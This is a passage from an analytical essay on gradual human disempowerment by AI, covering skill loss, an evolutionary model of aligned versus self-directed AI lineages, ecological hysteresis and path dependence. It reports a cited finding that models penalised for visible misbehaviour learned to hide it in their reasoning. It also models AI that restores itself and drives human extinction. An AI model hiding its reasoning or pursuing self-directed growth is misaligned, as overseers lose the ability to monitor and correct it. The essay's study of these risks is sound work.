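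The other is that people put the time they save to good use. Contractor and Reyes's students used it to read more. The Chinese pupils saved 19 minutes per assignment, but their exam scores fell in every group of subjects.

We can't tell from existing data which pattern will prevail. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that AI companies' usage records cover huge numbers of people but mostly show them using skills they already have. Researchers can observe new skills forming in experiments, but only on a small scale. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) compares the main studies and concludes that none of them can replace a delayed test of how well people check claims after getting help from AI.

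A more decisive study would give some trainees AI from the start and others only after they had learned to work without it. Several years later, it would test both groups on the old skill without AI, on catching an AI's mistakes, and on the harder work that AI was supposed to free them for. The optimists would be right if the people who started with AI were worse only at the old skill. If they were worse at all three, starting with AI would have kept them from learning skills they still needed. The study should also measure how long they took to learn the old skill once taught, because a gap that closes in a month is a much smaller problem than one that takes ten years to close.

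## How adaptation could turn into loss of influence

Someone who has lost a job or a skill to AI can still vote, protest and choose what to buy. Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that these actions would slowly stop making much difference, until people had little influence over the economy, culture or the state. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the fullest statement of the hypothesis, argues that people could lose control without AI systems planning a takeover, because employers, audiences and governments would each have good reasons to hand over a little more to AI. Most accounts of AI catastrophe instead involve AI systems suddenly seizing power.

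### Why institutions serve people

Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep them that way deliberately, for example by voting and shopping, but also just by being needed, because these systems run on human work and thought.
3. If AI does the work and thinking instead, both kinds of influence weaken.
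4. These systems already reward some things that harm people, and AI could pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems affect one another. Money can buy political influence, for example, which can bring in more money.
6. If they all drift away from what people want, people could become unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and perhaps even to keep themselves alive.

The argument depends mostly on the second step. A person who buys a cup of coffee relies on farmers, drivers and baristas, most of whom work for their own benefit. The buyer can pay because somebody pays for the buyer's work too. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income goes to labour. So the economy serves coffee drinkers reasonably well even if nobody in the supply chain cares about them. Kulveit and colleagues think we underestimate this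 effect because nobody has ever lived without it.

Competition could remove human influence over what firms do. A firm that has a person approve every decision may lose to a firm that doesn't, and employers must pay minimum wages and social security contributions for people but not for AI. Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams win on efficiency but their work reflects human values less well, people could keep their jobs and still lose influence over what firms produce.

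In the past, an ideology that ruined its followers tended to run out of them, or their community lost out to others. This natural limit on harmful ideas would weaken if AI systems could keep spreading the ideology. Sydney, an emotional and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023, is a small example of a cultural pattern that suits machines. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text went into the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. People still did most of the spreading, and the harm was small.

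States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Even a dictator depends on police officers, who may refuse an order to shoot their neighbours. Kulveit and colleagues argue that automated surveillance and weapons would remove this check and make revolts easier to prevent.

### States that live on AI profits

Suppose a government collects 30% of all income in tax, and spending $10,000 on a child's schooling raises that child's lifetime earnings by $50,000. The government gets back $15,000, so it gains from educating children even if it cares nothing about them. If AI reduces the gain in earnings to $20,000, the government gets back only $6,000, which is less than it spent. It then has no financial reason to pay for schools, though it may still do so because voters want them.

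Kulveit and colleagues argue, following the sociologist Charles Tilly, that states extended rights and education partly because they needed capable workers and motivated soldiers. They also point to rentier states, which are funded by outside income such as oil revenue and can therefore more easily ignore their citizens. A government funded by taxes on AI profits might be in a similar position.

The comparison with oil states is useful, but people sometimes overstate it. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) states that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil money has paid for free health care and many government jobs. But both are monarchies whose citizens have little say in how they are governed. Oil states are therefore better evidence that people can lose influence than that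 they will be poor. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so a country's institutions before the money arrives probably matter a great deal.

*AI and the Economy* (2026) is more hopeful, arguing that growth from AI would enlarge the tax base and let governments provide more public goods without raising tax rates. This could well be true, but it doesn't address Kulveit and colleagues' worry that governments able to afford more public goods might have little reason to provide them.

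Mowshowitz agrees with nearly all of their argument, but in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* he doubts that taxes are the crucial source of citizens' influence, because many people who pay no income tax can vote. He puts more weight on people's ability to stop working or rebel. If he is right, automating the army and police would weaken citizens more than any change in where tax revenue comes from.

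Paying everyone an income from AI profits would protect people from poverty, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that it could shift the problem from the economy to the state. People would depend on the government for their income just as the government came to depend less on them.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

People could lose influence and still live well, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. If the economy grew 500-fold while people's share of income fell from 100% to 1%, they would be five times richer. In politics, elections might continue and public services improve, but ministers would rely on AI to write laws that neither they nor the voters understand. In culture, Kulveit and colleagues compare it to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before but whose cultures are marginal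 in the countries where they live.

Absolute disempowerment means that people struggle to meet basic needs or lose basic freedoms, even though the economy around them is rich. AI businesses might outbid people for land and energy, or firms might stop maintaining supply chains that only people need. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in this situation to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by a system they neither understand nor influence.

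Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, complained in a 2024 comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* that the word "disempowerment" blurs the difference between a world where people get less than 1% of income but live very comfortably and one where they starve. But the comfortable world is less secure if people can no longer object when conditions get worse.

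Loss of influence does not have to be permanent. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), permanent disempowerment requires people to lose both their influence and every realistic means of regaining it. Depending on AI is not enough by itself. A city depends on its water company, for example, but can still replace the company's managers.

### Which steps are niche construction

AI changes the selective environment of firms if it makes those that keep people in charge less likely to survive, and it changes the selective environment of culture if ideas spread better when machines can easily reproduce them. The fourth and fifth steps of the argument are mostly claims about such changes, as is the part of the third step that relies on competition. Researchers could test these claims by measuring which firms and practices spread and checking whether AI is the reason.

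The first two steps are arguments from political economy, as is the claim that a state living on AI profits would neglect its citizens. They concern bargaining power, which depends on what people can withhold and what officials would lose by ignoring them. The working horse is a suggestive parallel, but horses could not vote, and population genetics cannot predict what officials will do. The sixth step is a forecast that requires both halves of the argument to hold in most of the world at the same time.

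### A model of AI that depends on people

In 1863 the writer Samuel Butler suggested that machines would treat people kindly because they would depend on us. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) turns this idea into an evolutionary model and finds that dependence alone isn't enough.

Lo and Zhao's basic unit is an instance, a fixed amount of computing power that runs an AI system. Instances that inherit the same policy, such as those of one model family, form a lineage. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which lasts roughly three months to a year. An instance can use everything it earns to produce more instances, which they call self-directed behaviour. Or it can spend a share c of its earnings on a service to people, such as public health work, which they call aligned behaviour.

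A healthier human population might benefit every lineage, including those that did nothing to help. Lineages that spent resources on helping would then lose to those that didn't, as builders lose to free-riders in the model by Krakauer and his coauthors. Aligned behaviour can survive only if something specifically benefits the lineages that practise it.

In the model, that benefit comes from disasters. In each generation there is a probability p of a shock, such as a failure of shared software or electricity, that hits every instance at once. People then restore each aligned instance with probability s and each self-directed one with probability 1 − s. An instance that people restore leaves h_H copies in the next generation, and every instance leaves a further h_A copies that AI can restore without human help. If people give no rewards in normal times, the share of aligned behaviour that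 makes a lineage grow fastest in the long run is

f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/r

Here r = 2s − 1 is how much higher an aligned instance's chance of restoration is than a self-directed one's. The formula requires s > 1/2. If it gives a number below 0 or above 1, f* is 0 or 1, respectively.

The first term is the value of aligned behaviour as insurance, which is higher when shocks are common and the behaviour requires little sacrifice. The second is a deduction for human error, because a self-directed instance that people restore by mistake gets the benefit of the insurance without behaving in an aligned way. The third is a deduction for AI's ability to restore itself.

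Suppose p is 0.02 (a shock about once in 50 generations), c is 0.05 and s is 0.9. Then r is 0.8. If AI cannot restore itself at all, f* is 0.4 − 0.1225, or about 0.28. If AI can restore a fifth as much as people can, the third term is 0.245 and f* falls to about 0.03. It reaches zero once h_A/h_H is about 0.23. At that point, people could still restore more than four times as much as AI could, but helping them would no longer be advantageous.

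A mixture does best because growth multiplies from one generation to the next. With the same numbers and no self-restoration, this is how lineages of different kinds compare after 49 normal generations and one shock, relative to a fully self-directed lineage:

| Aligned share | Effect of normal generations | Effect of the shock | Final relative size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 28% | 0.50 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
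| 100% | 0.08 | 9 | 0.73 |

The fully aligned lineage loses too much in normal times, and the self-directed one loses too much during the shock. But this works only if people are good at telling the two kinds of behaviour apart. If s were below about 0.78, f* would be zero even with no self-restoration.

### When some alignment is too little

The share of aligned activity that is best for AI lineages may not be enough for people. Lo and Zhao assume that aligned activity raises human population growth, that self-directed activity lowers it, and that both effects get stronger as AI becomes more abundant. If a unit of aligned activity helps as much as a unit of self-directed activity harms, and the effects can grow without limit, people need more than half of AI activity to be aligned, so the 28% in the example would be too little. If the benefit is three times the harm, 25% is enough, but the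 aligned share would fall below that if AI restored even about 2% as much as people can.

In the model, what happens next depends on whether AI can restore itself without people. If it can't, it cannot drive the human population to zero, because as people become fewer, they can restore less of the AI. Each shock then destroys more of it, and people recover. If AI can restore itself well enough to outgrow people without their help, a shortage of aligned behaviour eventually leads to human extinction.

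Luck also affects the outcome. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations with the same starting conditions, in which a larger human population could restore more AI. In 52% of them, the human population grew enough within ten human generations to push the aligned share above the level people needed. One successful run had five shocks in the first human generation, which held AI back while the human population grew, whereas a failed run had only one shock in that period.

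The conditions that favour aligned behaviour can also disappear. As the AI population grows, each system may receive too little restoration from humans, or selection may favour lineages that devote resources to restoring themselves. People may also stop checking which systems deserve help, because checking takes effort and everyone benefits from it, including those who don't check.

Direct human control can replace this selective help for a while, but heavy penalties can favour systems that only appear to comply. Lo and Zhao cite an experiment in which developers penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning, and the models learned to hide it. If controls ended, people then restored instances at random, and shocks were rare, a fully aligned lineage that spent 5% of its earnings on people would shrink relative to a self-directed one. Within 50 generations, the ratio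 of its size to the other's would fall to about 8% of its starting value.

Lo and Zhao use a similar model for people's ability to manage without AI. Suppose keeping that ability reduces a person's number of children by 30%, and each human generation has a 3% chance of an AI failure in which only independent people can reproduce. Selection then favours keeping the ability in only one-tenth (3/30) of cases. As AI gets more reliable, this share falls, and so does people's power to restrain AI. People would probably lose the ability through lack of practice long before selection had much effect.

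### What the model leaves out

The most important assumption is that people give no rewards in normal times. With the numbers above, aligned behaviour would take over completely if each rewarded instance received a reward worth just 6.25% of its normal earnings, because the expected reward would then cover the cost. Customers already pay for AI systems they find useful and cancel those they don't, so rewards of this size seem possible. But people don't always reward what is good for them, as Claude users' high ratings of risky conversations suggest, and such rewards would lower s.

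Lo and Zhao also assume that self-directed AI harms people, rather than deriving this from an account of the economy. They further assume that instances within a lineage behave independently. If all instances had to act the same way in each generation, mixing behaviours would offer no protection, and with the example's numbers, selection would favour no aligned behaviour at all.

Nobody has good estimates of the main quantities. Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 random combinations from ranges they considered illustrative, assuming that AI could not restore itself. Only 2.4% gave enough aligned behaviour for human survival. More favourable ranges for four of the quantities raised this to 99.7%. Keeping the original ranges but adding a reward of 20% in normal times raised it to 36.4%. As Lo and Zhao say, these figures are not probabilities of what will happen.

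Developers also still choose which AI systems to copy, so the model describes a more independent kind of AI than today's. But it exposes a gap in Butler's argument and in the second step of Kulveit and colleagues' argument. Farmers who bred fast-growing chickens needed the birds but gained nothing from treating them well. An institution can need people in the same way, so people are protected only if those who treat them badly lose something by it.

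### Would people resist?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios contain only feedback that makes things worse. But people who lose jobs or freedom organise, and in niche construction terms their resistance is counteractive. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 Hollywood's writers went on strike, partly to limit the use of AI. Jedlička adds that many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier groups were.

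Jedlička also doubts that AI would spread the same way everywhere. The European Union has stricter rules on AI and stronger protections for workers than the United States, while China's government controls companies and public debate. Even the expectation of powerful AI might provoke enough opposition to redirect its development before it arrives, which he calls a social singularity.

Kulveit and colleagues consider protest and revolution, but mainly to explain how AI could make them easier to suppress. Jedlička is right that this leaves out a lot. Billions of people seem unlikely to accept losing their livelihoods without resisting, and a country that took a different course could show others an alternative.

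But resistance doesn't always succeed. Jedlička accepts that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and that a failed uprising can strengthen those in power. He also says that disempowerment could continue for a long time before people revolted. By then they might have less bargaining power, since a strike does less damage when machines can do more of the work. Opposition is therefore likely to achieve most while employers and governments still need the protesters, but at that stage many people have lost little and see less reason to protest.

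Different rules in different countries help only if the stricter countries can keep theirs. If AI gave a rival a large military or economic advantage, those countries would come under pressure to loosen their rules. The prediction of a worldwide loss of influence depends heavily on how large that advantage would be, which is still uncertain.

### Aristocrats and kings

Barnett replied to Kulveit's 2025 post about the paper by asking whether a peaceful loss of human power would be so bad. The aristocracy lost much of its relative power during the Industrial Revolution, and few people regret it. Individual aristocrats were not necessarily worse off, and most other people gained. Barnett thinks that humans and AI systems could likewise both benefit from trade, and that AI systems might have interests that deserve moral weight. People would no longer earn much from work, but they could live off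 property protected by law, much as retirees do.

The same history can serve as a warning. Beren Millidge notes in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) that a small landowning class held almost all the capital before the Industrial Revolution. He uses that class's decline to question whether owning everything at the start would keep people in charge. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's coauthors, adds in a podcast interview that English aristocrats had political connections and could see the change coming, but a huge new source of wealth still grew up mostly without them.

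Aristocrats also had a fallback that humans might lack. Those who lost their estates could still become lawyers or marry bankers, because their work and company were worth as much as anyone else's. Retirees live among working people who expect to retire and so want the law to protect pensions. AI systems would not expect to retire, so they would not have this reason to protect human property, although their owners might.

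The old elite's decline was also not always peaceful. A reader commenting on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay by the AI researcher Tom Davidson, points out that Charles I of England and Louis XVI of France were both beheaded after defying their parliaments. Later British kings gave up power knowing what could happen if they refused. This weakens Barnett's case that such a loss of power would be peaceful. But it is also a problem for Kulveit and colleagues, since it suggests that those in power don't usually let themselves lose it unless someone forces them.

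The history of the aristocracy shows that a group can lose its dominance and still live comfortably, but in that case other people took over and everyone's labour still had value. Whether human decline would also be acceptable if AI systems benefited from it depends on whether those systems have interests, which we can't learn from that history.

### Owners, leaders and voters

Davidson's own objection is that people would keep control if AI were aligned, in the ordinary sense of reliably doing what its users want. People would no longer earn wages, but the owners of capital would still receive income from it, and AI could invest for them as skilfully as for anyone else. As the main customers, they would still influence culture. The presidents and chief executives who control the most powerful AI systems would have truthful advisers to warn them if they were about to lose power. Davidson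 thinks there are few enough of these leaders that they could agree to stop.

He accepts that ordinary people could lose out badly under these conditions. But he thinks power would become concentrated in a small elite, rather than everyone being disempowered. He guesses that the disempowerment of everyone, if AI is aligned, is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

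The economist Tyler Cowen was also unconvinced by the paper, and Mowshowitz replied that owning an AI system is different from controlling it. Suppose two investment funds use equally good AI, but one requires a person to understand and approve each trade. The other will be faster and will probably make more money, so clients will move to it. People will then make fewer of the decisions, even though no AI has disobeyed. Mowshowitz's argument is strong for day-to-day decisions but weaker for goals, because the owner of the faster fund can still collect the profits and tell the AI to stop.

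The original paper's reply to Davidson questions whether the people nominally in charge would keep real control. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name through His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king no longer decides how to spend them. Similarly, an AI system working for a government department might serve the institution rather than the minister. If AI systems served the state in general, politicians might end up approving whatever the systems proposed. If they served the president personally, the president could become a dictator. A country could try to avoid both outcomes by making AI systems answer to courts and parliament as well, but it would have to set that up deliberately.

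Another reply is that people without wages have less to fall back on if someone breaks the rules. Today a person who loses their savings can go on working, while a pensioner whose pension disappears may go hungry. If everyone lived on investments or government payments, everyone would be in the pensioner's position. Their security would then depend on courts and governments continuing to enforce their property rights, even though those institutions would need them less.

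Voters might be safer than this suggests if each had an AI adviser that truthfully represented their interests, as Davidson proposes. But he also imagines that people might prefer AI that flatters them, and that companies might stop selling AI that doesn't. He considers this unlikely, though more convincing than he had expected.

Davidson's objection is therefore strongest against the claim that everyone would lose influence, including the owners of the most powerful AI systems. It is much weaker against the claim that most people would, and the difference between the two claims may not matter much to someone who owns no shares and holds no office. He also argues that there is less need to act now because a gradual problem gives people time to study it and respond, perhaps with the help of much better AI. That is reasonable for changes that people can still undo once they agree the changes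 are harmful.

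## Why some environmental changes cannot simply be undone

People can agree that a change is harmful, remove its cause, and still not get the old conditions back. Ecologists have often found this after pollution was cut or a lost predator was reintroduced. Four obstacles can prevent recovery, and a single case may involve several of them.

One reason is that the altered environment persists, as a beaver's dam does after the beavers have left. Another is that the organisms affected by it have changed. Maize, for example, doesn't turn back into its wild ancestor when farmers abandon a field. *Niche construction and conservation biology* warns that populations dependent on an engineered habitat may be unable to cope with its loss.

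Feedback can also hold the new state in place. In the early 1980s a disease killed most of the sea urchins that grazed on Caribbean reefs, and seaweed overgrew the coral. *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems* (Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues, 2001) reports that the seaweed tends to stay because adult seaweed is less palatable to grazing animals and stops coral larvae from settling.

Finally, people who benefit from the change may maintain it. Scheffer and colleagues describe African woodlands that people and large numbers of elephants are destroying. The trees could return if there were fewer grazing animals, but national parks want elephants because tourists come to see them. Jedlička imagines a similar situation with AI, in which people who work for AI companies, or for the firms that serve and supply them, would share an interest in keeping the industry growing, regardless of its effects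 on others.

### A lake that stays cloudy

Shallow lakes provide some of the best evidence for the third obstacle. In a clear lake, underwater plants take up nutrients, hold down the mud and shelter the tiny animals that eat algae. Sewage and fertiliser feed the algae, which cloud the water. If it gets too cloudy, the plants die. The nutrients they would have taken up are then left for the algae, and fish eat the tiny animals and stir up the mud as they look for food.

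*Balls, cups, and quasi-potentials* (2015) uses a simple model of such a lake. With its constants filled in, and a for the inflow, it is

dx/dt = a − x + x⁸/(1 + x⁸)

Here x is the amount of phosphorus in the water and a is the rate at which phosphorus flows in. The lake loses phosphorus at rate x, as some washes out and some sinks. The last term is the feedback from phosphorus that returns from within the lake. It is close to 0 when x is small, one half when x is 1, and close to 1 when x is large.

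The lake settles where gains equal losses. For some inflows this can happen at two different levels, and the lake's history determines which one it reaches:

| Inflow a | Phosphorus if a has risen slowly from 0 | Phosphorus if a has fallen slowly from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 1.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.45 |
| 0.6 | 0.62 | 1.57 |
| 0.7 | 1.68 | 1.68 |

Suppose farms around a clean lake gradually use more fertiliser. Phosphorus in the water (x) rises roughly in step with the inflow (a), and the lake still looks healthy when a is 0.6. When a reaches about 0.66, x is about 0.77, and a little more phosphorus now increases recycling by more than it increases losses. Phosphorus can no longer settle near that level, so x climbs to about 1.64.

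Now suppose the farmers cut back. At an inflow of 0.6, where the lake used to be clear, phosphorus stays at 1.57 because recycling alone supplies nearly a full unit. Cuts to 0.5 and 0.4 don't clear the water either. The lake clears only when inflow falls below about 0.39. Losses then exceed gains until phosphorus has dropped from about 1.20 to 0.39. To recover, the lake needs an inflow about 40% lower than the one that tipped it. This is hysteresis, and real lakes can show it. Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands lost most of its underwater plants around 1970 and got them back in the 1990s, at a much lower phosphorus concentration than when it lost them.

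A lake can also become fragile with little visible change. When a is 0.5, the tipping point is at x = 1, so a storm could raise phosphorus from 0.50 to 0.95 and the lake would still recover. When a is 0.6, the lake settles at 0.62 and the tipping point is about 0.90, so the margin between them has shrunk from 0.50 to 0.28. Scheffer and colleagues call this margin resilience, and point out that people tend to blame the final shock for a collapse. In 1947 a hurricane wiped out the water plants in Lake Apopka in Florida and probably triggered its collapse, but years of farming had already made the lake vulnerable.

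By the same arithmetic, anything that briefly pushes x from 1.45 to below 1 while a is at 0.5 will let the lake clear without a further cut in inflow. Managers have done something like this by removing most of a lake's fish, which works if the nutrient level isn't too high.

Feedback doesn't always cause hysteresis. Hysteresis in this model requires recycling to rise by more than one unit for each extra unit of phosphorus, at least over some range. With an exponent of 8, the steepest rise is about 2. With an exponent of 2, it would be only 0.65, and the lake would recover along the same path it took as it deteriorated. Scheffer and colleagues therefore say that neither a feedback nor a sudden shift is enough to prove that a system has two stable states. Capon and colleagues (2015) reviewed the evidence for freshwater and found it mainly limited to shallow lakes in temperate regions. Most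 studies that used terms such as "stable states" lacked convincing evidence or suitable data.

### What the lake's variables could mean for AI

For a country's accounting firms, x could be their dependence on AI, measured by how much work they would have to turn away without it. The inflow a is the outside pressure to depend on AI more, such as low AI prices and clients who want faster answers. The loss term is whatever reduces dependence, such as hiring people who can do the work without AI and giving them practice.

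The feedback would come from how others adjust. Once most firms rely on AI, colleges may stop teaching the older methods, and software companies may drop the features that people needed to work by hand. Tax authorities may start asking for more detail than a person could supply in time. These changes would make it harder for a firm to manage without AI, even one that never wanted it. If the price of AI then doubled, most firms might keep paying, even though the same price would once have stopped them from adopting it.

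To test for hysteresis, a researcher would compare the price at which firms take up AI with the price at which they give it up. The comparison is difficult because the quality of AI changes often. A firm that keeps its AI system after a price rise may be stuck with it, or the system may have become more valuable. The thresholds of 0.66 and 0.39 come from the lake equation and can't be used to estimate thresholds for accountants. Researchers would also need evidence that the feedback is steep enough to create two stable states at all.

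### Wolves without willows

Restoration projects test these ideas more directly because people have tried to reverse the change. By the early 1920s, people had wiped out the wolves and cougars in Yellowstone National Park. Elk then ate the willows along small streams in the north of the park. Beavers needed willows for food and building, so they left. Without their dams, the streams cut deeper into the ground, and the water table sank away from the willows' roots.

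The US government began returning wolves to Yellowstone in 1995, while cougars and grizzly bears were recovering on their own. Elk numbers fell, partly because people hunted them outside the park. If the loss of predators had been the only obstacle, the willows should have grown back.

*Does restoring apex predators to food webs restore ecosystems?* (Hobbs, Johnston et al., 2024) reports a 20-year experiment on that question. In 2001 the researchers chose four areas, fenced some plots to keep grazing animals out, and built imitation beaver dams in some fenced and some unfenced plots. Willows reached the height expected of a restored stand only in plots with both a dam and a fence. Willows in untreated plots stayed short, as did those at 21 other randomly chosen sites.

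*Understanding controls on state-transition of riparian willow ecosystems on Yellowstone's northern range*, a conference summary of the same experiment, reports that after 17 years willows had grown by 60 cm in untreated plots and by more than 500 cm in plots with both a dam and a fence. Growth in plots with only a dam or only a fence was in between.

The fenced plots without dams are the best evidence that the damage outlasts its cause. Almost nothing was eating those willows, yet they didn't fully recover, because they lacked the water that beavers used to hold back. In the unfenced plots, browsing fell much less than elk numbers did, because bison herds grew as elk declined and wolves seldom kill bison. This is a different problem from hysteresis, because the original pressure had partly returned, with bison replacing elk.

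Hobbs and colleagues conclude that the ecosystem is in an alternative stable state. But a 20-year study is too short to tell a lasting state from a very slow recovery. Hobbs says in a Colorado State University press release, *Apex predators not a quick fix for restoring ecosystems, 20-year study finds* (2024), that he can't rule out that the predators will restore the ecosystem over the next 40 years.

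Other ecologists think the willows have already done much better than this. In 2025 William Ripple and colleagues used the same height measurements to calculate that the volume of the willows' crowns had grown by about 1,500% between 2001 and 2020. MacNulty, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Flawed analysis invalidates claim of a strong Yellowstone trophic cascade*, reply that the calculation mostly restates the growth in height as a larger number. In the team's formula, volume rises with height to the power of 3.25, so a willow that becomes 2.35 times as tall counts as 16 times as big, an increase of 1,500%. They also point out that only three of the 22 plots measured in 2020 had been measured in 2001. Cooper worked on the original experiment, so he isn't a neutral judge, but these objections are easy to check and seem right.

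A review of about 170 publications, led by the ecologist Chris Wilmers, found that the effects of Yellowstone's predators on its plants were weaker and more complicated than early studies suggested. According to Inside Climate News' *Reintroduced Carnivores' Impacts on Ecosystems Are Still Coming Into Focus*, researchers on both sides of the argument nevertheless mention an alternative stable state. Wilmers thinks it would have been better to keep the beavers and wolves than to lose them and try to restore them later.

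### Beavers without a forest

Yellowstone's willows suffer from a lack of beavers, but beavers harm the trees of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America. People brought them there from North America in 1946. According to CR2, a Chilean climate research centre, the population has grown from 50 to more than 100,000 and built more than 200,000 dams. The native southern beeches evolved without beavers and are not adapted to the flooding the dams cause.

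Martínez Pastur, Cellini and colleagues (2021), in *Landscape Variables Influence over Active Restoration Strategies of Nothofagus Forests*, studied places that beavers had abandoned at least five years earlier. Where beavers had cut trees but not flooded the ground, the forest was growing back well on its own, much as it does after a storm or logging.

Grassy meadows covered the ground that had been under water. Earlier work had found that such meadows can stay without young trees for more than 20 years after the beavers leave. The water had killed both the mature trees and the small seedlings that normally survive in the shade and grow when a gap opens. The total cross-sectional area of living trunks in cut areas was still 23% of that in the untouched forest, compared with 1% to 5% in flooded areas. Fewer seeds therefore reached the meadows, and those that did had to compete with thick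 grass in wet soil.

The researchers also planted beech seedlings about 5 cm tall in small cleared patches at one site. Three years later, 39% were alive just upstream of the old dams, 21% at the far end of the ponds, and 46% in the cut areas. So trees can survive in the meadows if someone plants them and removes the grass. When a hardier species of beech was planted without clearing, 4% of the plants were alive after one season where less than 400 mm of rain falls a year, compared with 41% where it is wetter.

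Argentina and Chile have agreed to eradicate the beavers. Doing so would prevent new damage and let the cut areas recover, but the flooded areas would probably stay meadows for decades unless people planted trees there. The cut and flooded areas had the same beavers and climate, and differed mainly in how much of the old forest was left to regrow from. A profession that has lost its teachers and trainees is like the flooded areas, because it has little left to regrow from.

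### When governments took AI away

Two governments have briefly created something like a removal experiment with AI. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT there until 28 April. Economists could then use GitHub records to compare Italian programmers with programmers in countries that still had access.

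Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, found that the output of Italian programmers fell by about half in the first two working days after Italy banned ChatGPT, then recovered. Searches for ways around internet blocks rose at the same time. They concluded that people quickly found a way back to ChatGPT or something similar, and that looking for it had taken time. If so, many programmers may not have been without AI for long, and the recovery doesn't show that they could easily manage without it.

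The same economists later studied a larger group of programmers, comparing the week before the ban with the first week of the ban. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), less experienced Italian programmers produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced ones got less routine work done. *Beyond Code* (2025) compared Italy with France and Portugal over 16 weeks, including the month after access returned. It found that access to ChatGPT raised programmers' output by about 6%, and that beginners gained mainly in output.

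These findings on beginners conflict. The studies covered different periods, compared Italy with different countries and measured output differently, and GitHub shows only part of a programmer's work. Losing ChatGPT seems to have done little lasting harm to Italian programmers in 2023, but the evidence seems too limited to say much more about who gained or lost.

The second withdrawal affected newer and much stronger models. On 12 June 2026 the US government told Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that Anthropic shut off both models for every customer to make sure it complied. Customers got them back on 1 July. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes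 frustration among security and technology firms, but that doesn't show how much work they lost. Customers could also still use Anthropic's older models and its rivals' models.

We can't learn much about long dependence from either interruption. ChatGPT had been public for only four months when Italy blocked it, so nearly every professional programmer there had learned to program without it. The two Anthropic models had been available for only days, according to LeoDex's *Trump administration freezes Anthropic's frontier AI models over export controls*. Both cases are like reducing the inflow while the lake is still clear. If x has risen only from 0.4 to 0.5 when the inflow drops, x drops too, and an observer might wrongly conclude that the lake will always recover.

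Even after dependence has set in, a short interruption can mislead people about whether it can be reversed. A lake stuck at x = 1.45 with an inflow of 0.5 would recover fully if the inflow were cut to 0.3 for long enough. But if the cut lasts one unit of time, in which a lake with no inflow or recycling would lose 63% of its phosphorus, x falls only to about 1.30 and climbs back once the inflow returns. The cut would have to last nearly four units to take x below the tipping point. Similarly, a firm that expects AI to return in three weeks will probably postpone work or borrow another tool. It won't rehire the people it used to employ, so nobody learns whether it still could.

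Short interruptions can also make people seem more dependent than they are. A programmer may be confused for two days and then manage perfectly well. To study long-term dependence, researchers would need people who had used AI heavily for years to go without it, with no easy workaround, for long enough to reorganise, and few people would volunteer for that.

The American order may have had its largest effect on people's plans. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) suggests that other countries could conclude from it that they should not build their future on American AI. Customers who expect another suspension have a reason to keep a second supplier, or a few people who can still do the job. If enough customers did so, this suspension would have made later ones easier to cope with.

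### How economies get stuck

Economists have studied a similar problem, called path dependence, since the 1980s. Early events, even small ones, can determine which of several outcomes an economy reaches. Paul David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) made the typewriter keyboard the standard example. Typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew them. August Dvorak patented a different layout in 1936, which David argued was faster but came too late to replace QWERTY.

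Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) showed how this can happen even when everyone chooses sensibly. Suppose technology A is worth 10 to its first user and gains 0.1 in value with each further user, while technology B starts at 4 and gains 0.3. The first person picks A, which makes A more attractive to the second person, who also picks it, as does everyone after them. After 100 people have adopted A, it is worth 20 to the next user. B would be worth 34 if it had as many users, but it has none and is still worth 4. Nobody gains by switching alone, though everyone might gain if they all switched together.

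Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubt that this happens often. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) they re-examined the evidence for Dvorak's keyboard. The best-known test in its favour, which the US Navy ran in 1944, was badly designed, and Dvorak himself had probably been involved in it. A government study in 1956 found that retraining typists on his layout wasn't worth the cost. So QWERTY, the most famous case of a market choosing the wrong technology, may not have been the wrong choice.

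They also argued more generally that if a better technology exists, its owner can profit by subsidizing early users. In the example, new users would at first need a discount of 16 to choose B over A, then slightly less each time as B spread. The discounts would total about 435 before B could compete without them, if A stayed at 20. With enough later users, the owner could earn that back by charging them for some of B's extra value.

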